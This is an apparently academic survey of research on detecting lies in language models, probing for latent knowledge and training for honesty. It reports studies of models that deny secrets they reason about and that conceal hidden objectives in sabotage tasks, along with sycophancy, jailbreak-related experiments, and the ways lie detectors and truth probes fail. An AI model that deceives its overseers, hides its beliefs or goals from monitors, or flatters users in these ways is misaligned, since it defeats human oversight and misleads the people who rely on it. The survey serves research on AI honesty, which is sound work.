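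This procedure is partly circular. To label a denial as a lie, researchers need proof that the model believes the opposite, but any method that provides this proof is itself a lie detector. The test can therefore include only lies that some method already detects, and its results might not hold for other lies. Similarly, a polygraph tested on suspects whose emails prove their guilt might not work on suspects who were careful about what they wrote.

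The circularity most obviously favours the detector that reads the model's reasoning. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but Cooney and colleagues treat this score as partly an artefact because they had kept only the lies that were visible in the reasoning. The problem is less serious for the other detectors, which didn't use the reasoning that established the belief, but their scores are still weak evidence of how they would perform on a model that hides its belief everywhere. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a certain goal".

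### A belief held anywhere or a belief held at the time

Cooney and colleagues count a model's statement as a lie only if the model knows, in that conversation, that it is lying. They note that some earlier studies count a statement as a lie if the model holds a contrary belief in any context. In terms of Elga and Rayo's access table, the stricter rule compares the statement with the row for the current situation, and the looser rule allows a comparison with any row.

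Ordinary usage supports the stricter rule. Someone who knows a meeting is on Tuesday but says "Wednesday" in a moment of confusion has made a mistake rather than lied. The stricter rule also suits detectors that read activations, because if the contrary belief plays no part in producing the statement, there may be nothing for them to find. The looser rule is much easier to apply because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie when questioned further, so researchers usually have to look for its beliefs in other conversations.

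The choice could explain some failures of lie detectors. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. They suggest, among other explanations, that a model playing a company's spokesperson may believe different things in that role. If so, some statements labelled as lies were sincere, and the detector may have learned to recognise a change of context.

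### Personas and the default belief

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, adopt a version of the looser rule. They define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked this belief by sampling five answers to each question, and kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, even if it fits the persona the model has adopted, because a false claim can harm users whatever the model's internal reason for making it.

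Researchers gave three models prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and collected 8,916 responses. The 15 personas included a medieval physician, an astrologer and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For every question, each model gave a correct answer as an assistant and a false one as the persona.

Most existing probes separated these answers well, but a probe could do this just by recognising the persona's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the *same* persona prompt. They also built tests in which the false answer was the more probable one, agreed with the persona's private belief, or followed an instruction that the true answer broke. In one test of compliance, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means that a probe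 tended to rank false answers as more honest than true ones:

| Probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo type | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

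On this model, most of the existing probes classified an answer that obeyed the instruction as honest, whether or not it was true. The new probe's training data included true answers that broke an instruction, so its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising. Its high score with the same persona prompt is better evidence, because its training data included no personas.

Compliance doesn't explain every failure. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.17 with the same persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that they have not found all the confounding factors. Another possibility is that the probe was tracking the belief active in the conversation. If a sincere flat-earther says that the Earth is round, the honest reply to "Did you lie?" is "yes", and a probe that followed the persona would rank the answers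 in reverse. The test of the persona's belief seems to count against this, but its prompt only described a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. A model may take on a flat-earther's outlook more fully than that character's arithmetic. (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses truth probes to investigate this difference between playing a character and taking on its beliefs.)

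It can also be unclear which proposition a fictional persona asserts. A wizard from Harry Potter's world says that a winged horse is a living animal. If this means that winged horses are alive in the story, it is true and consistent with the assistant's belief that none exist in reality. The new probe did worst on fictional personas, scoring 0.69 for the wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training on so much text about these worlds has entangled facts about them with facts about the real one.

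### Which results depend on the view

Whether a model counts as lying can depend on entailment, as it does for the models that hide the user's gender. One of them writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then tells the user, "I don't have any information about your gender." The two statements conflict because knowing that someone is female entails having information about their gender, but the reply doesn't negate the sentence in the reasoning or a paraphrase of it. On the third view, this is a clear lie. On the string or paraphrase view, a researcher would also need evidence that the model accepts "I have information about your gender". On the fourth view, the French translations are evidence of the belief even though they never state it.

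The flat-earther is harder to classify. On the string view, the model's answers after the persona's prompt and after the assistant's prompt don't conflict, because they are forecasts of different texts. On the second and third views, they conflict if the model has the same credences in every conversation, but not if the persona has its own. An interpretationist would check whether the model acts on the belief when something depends on it. If it calls the Earth flat in conversation but plots a flight along a curved route, the better explanation is that it is performing, so its statement may not be an assertion.

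MASK's lie rates therefore depend on which view we choose. If a model had to accept a paraphrase or a consequence of a proposition before we credited it with a belief, different statements would count as lies. The failures on von Klinski and colleagues' tests depend less on this choice. They kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so the lies in their data are also false statements, and we can describe the result as a failure to rank true answers above false ones, without mentioning belief. A truth detector that ranks "[11]" above "(13)" because of its brackets makes a mistake whatever the model's confidence attaches to.

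The fall in accuracy that Cooney and colleagues report also holds whatever the models believed, since the detectors did worse at separating denials of the secret from honest answers to similar questions. Whether the detectors missed lies depends on the models' beliefs. If the models denied the secret by reflex, without believing that the denials were false, a detector that didn't flag them made no mistake. That is hard to accept for a model that has just written down what it is about to deny, but it is possible for the older models whose makers checked only their behaviour.

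## Which proposition a probe for latent knowledge finds

Lie detectors look for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes. Research on latent knowledge tries to recover the belief itself, even when no human can check the answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated the difficulty with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera, and a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The system has predicted the theft in detail, so something inside it distinguishes a vault that contains the diamond from one that doesn't. Its developers want to add a reporter, a component that uses this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

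The developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would give identical answers on those cases as long as people judge them correctly. A direct translator reports the system's latent knowledge about whether the diamond is in the vault, so after the theft it answers "no". A human simulator predicts whether a person watching the camera would think the diamond is there, so it answers "yes".

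To train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, researchers need statements whose truth value people already know. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that other properties coincide with truth on such data, including being true and easy to verify online, and being accepted by scientists. A probe for any of these properties would fit the labels perfectly but could still give wrong answers on unsettled questions, the questions that make latent knowledge worth looking for.

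### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to look for truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true or both be false. It has three steps:

1. The researcher turns each question into two texts, x⁺, which ends with "Yes", and x⁻, which ends with "No".
2. A program records the model's activations for both texts. It subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
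3. The program trains a probe that gives each text a score p between 0 and 1, and chooses the probe with the lowest average loss:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would make the first term zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The final score for "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 for the first pair.

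Negation is the only logical constraint here, and it is very weak. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proved this in 2023, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, such as 1 if the question has an odd number of letters. Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

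The second term is 0 because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The final score is h. A probe that counts letters can therefore have the lowest possible loss, just as a perfect truth probe can.

The proof concerns what the loss allows. A linear probe can find only features that the activations encode linearly, which probably excludes the parity of a letter count but includes many other features. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, the probes often sorted the reviews by that word instead of by whether they were positive. Adding the opinion of a character called Alice could make a probe track her opinion, which is uncomfortably close to a human simulator.

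### Adding paraphrase and entailment

An obvious remedy is to add more logic. The researcher could penalise different scores for paraphrases x and x′, and a higher score for P than for Q when P entails Q:

[p(x) − p(x′)]² and max(0, p(P) − p(Q))²

Suppose the questions are whether the *Titanic* sank in 1912, in April 1912 and on 15 April 1912, each asked once with "sink" and once with "go down". This table counts the ways to answer all six questions with a firm yes or no and no penalty:

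| Constraints | Sets of answers with no penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Negation | 64 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 8 |
| Negation, paraphrase and entailment | 4 |

The new constraints remove most of the arbitrary features, including letter counts. The four remaining sets of answers correspond to the ship sinking on 15 April 1912, on another day that month, in another month that year, or not in 1912 at all. Further logical constraints can't narrow these down, because each set describes a possible world. Herrmann and Levinstein make the general point that "true at world w" is as coherent as "true". A probe for what is true in a novel where the ship sinks in 1915 would pass every logical test, and so would a probe for what a perfectly consistent person believes. Logical tests can therefore rule out the human simulator only if the simulated person is inconsistent.

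The researcher also has to supply the partition. Suppose they treat "1912" and "15 April 1912" as the same answer, as some methods for grouping answers do. The paraphrase penalty then pushes all six scores towards the same value. If the model believes that the ship sank on 14 April 1912, an accurate probe should answer "yes" for the year and the month and "no" for the 15th, but the training penalises that combination. A partition that is too coarse can therefore prevent the probe from finding the belief the researcher is looking for.

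Even a good partition makes a probe's success harder to interpret. A probe trained to give two wordings the same score may do so whether or not the model treats them as one claim. To learn something about the model, researchers would have to test the probe on wordings and entailments they left out of its training.

### Letting the model find the concept

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use logic only as a supplement. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model itself finds predictable, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It maximises

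U = α · Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

where x_i is an example, y_i is its label and α sets the relative importance of the two parts. One illustration has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Logic allows four labellings, since one claim in each pair must be true. The model's grasp of harmlessness makes it easiest to predict the labelling that favours honesty and correct code. This also settles which label means "true". Contrast-consistent search leaves that open, because reversing every score of a perfectly consistent probe doesn't change its loss.

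On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 90.9% accuracy after training on its own labels and 92.0% after training on correct labels. Contrast-consistent search reached 63.0%. On checking solutions to mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.0% after training on its own labels and 78.1% after training on correct labels, while contrast-consistent search reached 67.0%.

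In another test, the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, and the model trained on its own labels was right about 80%. A human simulator, which merely predicts the annotators' answers, should have scored about as badly as they did. This is good evidence that the method can recover information people lack, at least when the model already has a clear concept of what it is being asked.

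The method finds whichever concept comes most naturally to the model, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind. When it isn't, the method fails. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. High accuracy on TruthfulQA is evidence that the method hasn't found "what most people believe", but it doesn't exclude "what a well-informed person would say", which gives nearly the same labels.

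The partition comes from the rule for contradictions. For TruthfulQA and mathematics, the rule was that "two different answers cannot both be true". This holds when a problem has one numerical answer, but not for answers such as "1912" and "15 April 1912", which can both be true. Dropping the rule made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. But when the task was to judge which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, the method almost always gave every example the same label without the rule.

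### Do truth probes follow meaning?

If a probe has found a belief about the world, rewording a statement should not change the probe's score, and negating the statement should reverse it. Early probes failed the second test. Their original training data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on some negated sentences, but accuracy still fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added other negated sentences to a set of common facts.

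This could be the fault of the probe or of the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by training a new probe on each altered set of statements. If even a new probe can't separate true statements from false ones, the activations probably don't separate them well. The paper tests ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation or odd word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), and on French and Spanish translations.

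Negation did not harm a new non-linear probe, so Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failure came from the trained probes. The other changes did worsen performance. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.96 on simple statements and fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered AUROC more than its effect on predictability would suggest. Using a larger model didn't help, since the decline was steepest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

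Some of this is weak evidence about wording. A model that can't work out what a garbled sentence means can't evaluate its claim, so tests with typos measure reading comprehension as much as belief. Machine translation can also change what a sentence claims. Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases, because it is hard to automatically generate rewordings that are unusual enough but keep the same meaning.

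One study, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026), did test paraphrases. Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five models, trained one copy on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, and used a probe on their activations to tell the copies apart. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones. Zolfaghari concludes that the probe had learned something tied to the phrasing of the questions.

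However, this probe distinguished two versions of a model, not true statements from false ones, and Zolfaghari says the study doesn't test whether either version tracks the truth. Other probes could distinguish two copies almost perfectly even when their training data had nothing to do with honesty. The explanation in terms of phrasing is also doubtful, because for four of the five models, the same probes scored at least 0.99 on exam questions from a different benchmark, where the wording was entirely new. Replacing individual words also lowered scores about as much as translating a question into another language and back. Some feature common to all the reworded sets, such as how Zolfaghari prepared them, may therefore have mattered more than the amount of rewording.

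### Stable facts and unstable truth values

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, dispensed with truth probes and measured how far a question's representation moves when its presentation changes. They gave 16 models 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, varying the phrasing, format, surrounding context and language. For each question they calculated

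stability = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the distance the representation moved, divided by the typical distance between two questions of the same kind. A stability of 0.5 means that the change moved a question as far as the typical gap between two different facts. On factual questions, nine of the 16 models averaged less than 0.5. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Even so, changes in meaning affected the stability score more than changes in wording. In three models, swapping in a different fact changed the score by 0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for changes that kept the fact the same. Stability also predicted later accuracy. Among questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first answered correctly, it later got 83.8% of the more stable ones right under a new kind of variation, and 66.3% of the less stable ones.

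This result may be compatible with Haller and colleagues' finding that superficial changes make true and false statements hard to separate, because the studies measured different things. A model could consistently represent *which* fact a question is about but less consistently represent whether a statement about it is true. Shi and colleagues also corrected for movement shared by all the questions, which made up 93% to 96% of the total squared distance. If a new phrasing moves every statement in roughly the same direction, a probe trained on the old phrasing can fail even though the model still separates the facts. That would fit the negation results, where retraining the probe solved the problem.

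Both studies found that changing the language is especially disruptive, but neither establishes what a model's internal states are about. Shi and colleagues copied late-layer activations from an original question into a reworded one, which restored the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% for activations from a different question. But they took those activations from just before the model writes its answer, so the activations may encode the next word instead of a proposition about the world, as a defender of the string view would expect.

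### Four criteria for a belief

Since no single test is enough, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** It roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, works for combinations such as "P and Q", and gives the same result when a sentence is reworded.
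- **Uniformity:** Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- **Use:** The model relies on it when deciding what to write.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and checking whether the model's output changes. If they push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model that was going to recommend an umbrella in the rain might recommend a newspaper instead. This test rules out features that a probe can read but the model ignores. It is less effective at ruling out the human simulator, because a representation of what people believe would also be useful to a model trained on human text.

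Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the criteria to probes on whole layers and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering their activations reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data produced probes that worked consistently across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results to support the view that language models can have propositional attitudes, at least on some standard functionalist theories.

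The uniformity result shows that researchers can find a common direction for truth when they use varied data, but a probe trained on one subject might not find it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the four criteria with other proposals and sets a stricter test by requiring a probe to stay accurate on new phrasings or subjects.

### Scoring coherence

Nobody can score coherence without first deciding which sentences should agree. Suppose a probe gives these invented scores:

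- "The *Titanic* sank in 1912": 0.80
- "The *Titanic* went down in 1912": 0.74
- "The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912": 0.62

The largest inconsistency depends on the partition:

| Partition | Sentences that should have equal scores | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strings | None | None possible |
| Strict paraphrase classes | The two that give only the year | 0.06 |
| Same year | All three | 0.18 |

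If each string counts as a separate proposition, the probe can't fail a consistency test. Grouping strings by year makes the probe look three times as inconsistent as grouping only strict paraphrases does, but the extra gap isn't a fault, because the full date is a stronger claim than the year alone. Under the third view, the researcher would also check the entailments between claims, and this probe satisfies them.

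Tests that use only negation need similar decisions. "The *Titanic* sank in another year" looks like the negation of "The *Titanic* sank in 1912", but both would be false if the ship had never sunk. Contrast-consistent search avoids this problem by adding "Yes" and "No" to the same question.

The choice of probe can also affect measured coherence. Dies and colleagues repeated their measurements with two simpler probes. One gave similar results to their main probe, but the two simpler probes differed more clearly from each other. A moderate coherence score could therefore reflect the model's beliefs, the probe or the researcher's partition, and a report is hard to interpret if it doesn't describe the probe and the partition.

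### Why correct feedback isn't enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that perfect feedback during training doesn't guarantee an honest reporter. They represent the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. In one example, a system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it about sunshine, which the developers can't observe. An answer y about a variable Y is honest if no other value is more probable according to the system's own model of the world, A:

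Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations), for every alternative ŷ

During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, the system must reproduce them to earn as much reward as possible in all circumstances. A system that does this is an evaluation simulator, a broader term for what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator.

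The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A system that reports whether the code works then earns the same reward as one that reports what the engineer would conclude. A training method that selects only for performance may produce either one. Their answers differ only after training, when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

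So the theorem shows that failure is possible, but not inevitable. Real training methods favour some solutions over others that earn the same reward, and this bias might favour honesty. The blog experiment is a small piece of evidence that it sometimes does. The theorem also applies only to training that depends on the system's behaviour, so evidence from inside the system could in principle distinguish between these solutions. But a probe trained on labels that people can check has the same ambiguity.

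Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers think in terms of the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. This means assuming that we already know which proposition each answer is about, and even then the system isn't guaranteed to answer honestly.

### Concepts the model may not have

Without that assumption, a person's question may not correspond to any distinction the model makes. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. For example, a modern chemist couldn't honestly say how much phlogiston a piece of wood contains, because nothing in modern chemistry corresponds to phlogiston. Friedl and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be difficult even to define an honest answer.

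Partial mismatches are probably more common. Suppose a model distinguishes only three possibilities about the *Titanic*, with these weights:

| Possibility | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| It sank in the spring of 1912 | 0.70 |
| It sank at another time in 1912 | 0.10 |
| It didn't sink in 1912 | 0.20 |

The model's credence that the ship sank in 1912 is exactly 0.80, because that claim combines the first two possibilities. The claim that it sank in April 1912 covers only part of the first, so a credence in it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70. Further questions could close the gap that short answers left earlier, but not this one, because the model has no credence about the month.

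A probe would still return a single number for April, because its formula always produces one. If researchers had trained it on labeled statements about other shipwrecks, the number would look like a credence, but it might reflect how many of the spring sinkings in their data happened in April.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting from how a model itself represents possibilities, rather than from sentences in a human language. Researchers could then check whether a claim is a combination of the distinctions they find in the model. If it is, as with the claim about 1912, they could report a single credence, but otherwise, as with the claim about April, they would need to report a range to be accurate.

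## What honesty training rewards

Honesty training aims to make what a model says match what it believes. The training program can't observe beliefs, so it calculates rewards from outputs. Researchers therefore have to decide which outputs count as correct, as equivalent or as an admission. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe many of these methods with a single rule: if inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must be related in a corresponding way. For example, if two questions are paraphrases, their answers should mean the same thing. They argue that such relations are often easier to specify than the right behaviour for each input. But specifying the relations involves choosing a partition, and that choice affects which statements the training can make honest.

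### Rewards for a stated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to express doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q along with its answer, and added a penalty for poor calibration:

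reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being correct. Stating a confidence of 0.8 earns a reward of 0.96 if the answer is right and −0.64 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.64. Stating 1 would average 0.60, and stating 0.5 would average 0.55. In general, if the chance of being correct is p, stating p gives the highest average reward, p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

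The penalty is a proper scoring rule, a score that forecasters optimise by reporting the true probability. Some proper scoring rules can reward a model more for a wrong answer than for its best one. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 by giving that answer, but it could earn 0 by giving an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded penalties avoid this problem if correctness carries enough weight.

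The program that checks the model's answers determines which ones count as correct. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the program accepted only an exact match with the reference answer. Suppose a model is asked when the *Titanic* sank. It is 95% confident that the year was 1912, but estimates that the reference answer gives only the year in 40% of such questions. If it answers "1912", the stated confidence that earns the highest expected reward is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The reward trains the model to state the probability that its answer will pass the check. This equals the probability that the answer is true only if the check accepts every true answer.

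Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA and tested it on new questions and on six other question sets. They compared it with a model trained only for correctness, and with a separate classifier that learned to predict when that model was right:

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
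| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained for correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Model trained with the new reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with both kinds of training (63.0% and 62.1%). The AUROCs show that with the new reward, the model's confidence now distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which lowering every stated number by the same amount would not have achieved. Its confidence in rival answers to the same question also added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, but the totals were still too high on other datasets.

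These results don't establish that the confidence numbers reflect a belief the model already had. The classifier did nearly as well on HotpotQA, though it was a separate network predicting another model's mistakes. The trained model may have learned to make similar predictions about itself. Its advantage on unfamiliar questions is some evidence that it draws on information it also uses to answer, which is one of the explanations Damani and colleagues suggest.

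### Admitting ignorance

When only correct answers earn a reward, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which training models to reason often made them worse at declining to answer.

Adding a penalty for poor calibration doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A well-calibrated guess with probability p of being correct gets an average reward of p², which is more than the 0 for declining. The model therefore learns to attach a low number to its guess instead of declining. A developer who wants it to decline whenever p is below 0.5 could give "I don't know" a reward of 0.25, since p² is less than 0.25 exactly when p is below 0.5.

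The partition then determines what the model claims not to know. Suppose a model is 80% confident that the *Titanic* sank in 1912 and 30% confident that it sank on 15 April 1912. If the grader accepts only the full date, answering earns 0.3² = 0.09 on average, so the model should say "I don't know". If the grader accepts the year, answering earns 0.8² = 0.64 on average, so the model should say "1912". A strict grader can therefore train a model to say "I don't know" even when it knows the year.

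### Reporting hidden goals and behaviour

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The trained models were also more likely to confess to hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when a prompt pressured them not to. This was supervised training, which rewards the particular words of the example confessions, so the partition during training was the finest possible. The transfer to hidden objectives shows that the models learned more than those words. They may have learned to report what they believe about themselves, or to confess when questioned. Questioning models that have nothing to hide would help separate these explanations.

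Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, instead compared a model's descriptions of itself with what it did. They first trained a model to simulate 100 named coins with different biases. For half of the coins, it also learned to state the bias, but for the others it saw only sequences of flips. They then rewarded it for stating a bias q that made its own flips probable:

reward = h·log q + (n − h)·log(1 − q)

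Here h is the number of heads in n flips. The reward depends only on these two counts, so the partition groups sequences by their number of heads. A model that strictly alternated heads and tails would get full credit for reporting a fair coin, even though its flips were predictable.

This training used 40 coins and left out ten whose biases the model had never learned to state. On those ten, the fit between the stated biases and the model's own flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64 (1 would be perfect). A model trained directly on the true biases of the 40 coins reached 0.62. The model could therefore learn to report a feature of its behaviour for coins it had never been trained to describe.

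In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stated rules about when it refuses requests, and a jury of language models judged whether its responses followed them. When the researchers trained the rules to fit the responses, another model could use the rules to write requests that the Llama model would refuse 92% of the time, up from 36%. When they instead trained the responses to fit the rules, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

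Both kinds of training make a model's statements agree with its behaviour, but only the first aims at honesty in the ordinary sense. The second makes the statements true by changing the behaviour they describe. The two weren't fully separate, since training the rules also made the responses somewhat safer.

### Equal answers to equivalent prompts

Honesty also seems to require that a model not change its answer to please the user. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's answers to plain questions and trained it to give the same answers when the prompt also suggested a wrong one. The loss, as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives it, is

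loss = −Σ log p(y | x)

where y is the answer to the plain question and the sum runs over the altered prompts x. The method uses a different partition on each side. It treats the prompts as equivalent because they ask the same thing, but it compares the answers as strings. If the original answer was "In 1912", the training also discourages "1912".

Irpan and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions that they had not used in training. Gemma 3 27B resisted a wrong suggestion on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 89.2%, up from 86.0%. Each model's accuracy on the unaltered questions changed by about one percentage point.

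They also tried training the models so that their activations on the altered prompt matched those on the plain one. For most of the models, this reduced sycophancy about as much as training on answers did, but apparently in a different way. In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers moved the activations for the two prompts further apart. So a model can give matching answers without having matching internal states. This doesn't prove that the model's belief still varied between the prompts, because activations also represent the words of the prompt and other things unrelated to whether an answer is true.

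People can also disagree about whether a cue is irrelevant. One of the altered prompts states that a maths expert usually gives a particular answer. A model that is unsure of the answer could reasonably take this into account, so training it to ignore the expert could make its confidence more stable but less rational. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much.

*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* uses translation as the partition.

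The definition in that 2026 paper requires only that the answers in the two languages agree approximately after some adjustment of temperature in each, so the original probabilities can differ. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.7 in German could meet it, since a change of temperature can turn one into the other. This partition groups translations together without determining how confident the model is in the claim they express.

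Training for consistency can also spread a bad answer. Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that it can worsen faults a model already has, including sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues avoided training models to be consistently unsafe by keeping only prompts where the original response was safe.

### Training on a model's own deductions

An earlier method extended training from paraphrases to entailment. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had a model generate claims that follow from a starting claim and claims that contradict it. The model then estimated how likely each claim was to be true, and a program chose the most probable set of true/false labels that was logically consistent.

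Suppose the model gives "The *Titanic* sank in April 1912" a probability of 0.7 and "The *Titanic* sank in 1912" only 0.4. Treating the two estimates as independent gives:

| April 1912 | 1912 | Probability | Consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | 0.28 | yes |
| True | False | 0.42 | no |
| False | True | 0.12 | yes |
| False | False | 0.18 | yes |

The program rejects the most probable row and trains the model on both claims as true. The partition follows entailment, as on the third view, but here the model itself determines what entails what.

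With no outside information, this raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a set of factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. The share of contradictory pairs in which the model labeled both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. However, training only on the starting claims that the model rated likely, without any deductions, produced most of both improvements.

The method also helped the model answer questions about the consequences of new facts. For example, a model that learns Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister should change its answer about who the prime minister's wife is. After learning ten new facts, the model answered 41.7% of such questions correctly with the best version of the method and 0.7% with ordinary training. With 1,000 facts, the best result was 15.4%.

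Accuracy on questions about reversed facts rose from 2.2% to 48.3% for facts about someone's parent, but only from 3.7% to 10.7% when the model had learned a person's name before their description. Since the method writes out consequences and trains the model on them, a correct reversal may mean only that the reversed sentence appeared in the training text.

### A penalty for incoherent probabilities

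Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, a proposal revised in August 2026, would penalise incoherent probabilities directly. A researcher describes a set of possible outcomes and asks the model for the probability of various events. The penalty is the profit from the best Dutch book against the answers:

L = max over sets of bets of (the smallest profit in any outcome), with total stakes of at most 1

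If a model gives a probability of 0.60 that the ship sank in April 1912 but only 0.50 that it sank in 1912, someone can stake half a unit on 1912 and half a unit against April 1912 and gain at least 0.05 no matter when the ship sank. Inconsistency between paraphrases also counts, so probabilities of 0.80 and 0.65 for two wordings of the same claim would incur a penalty of 0.075.

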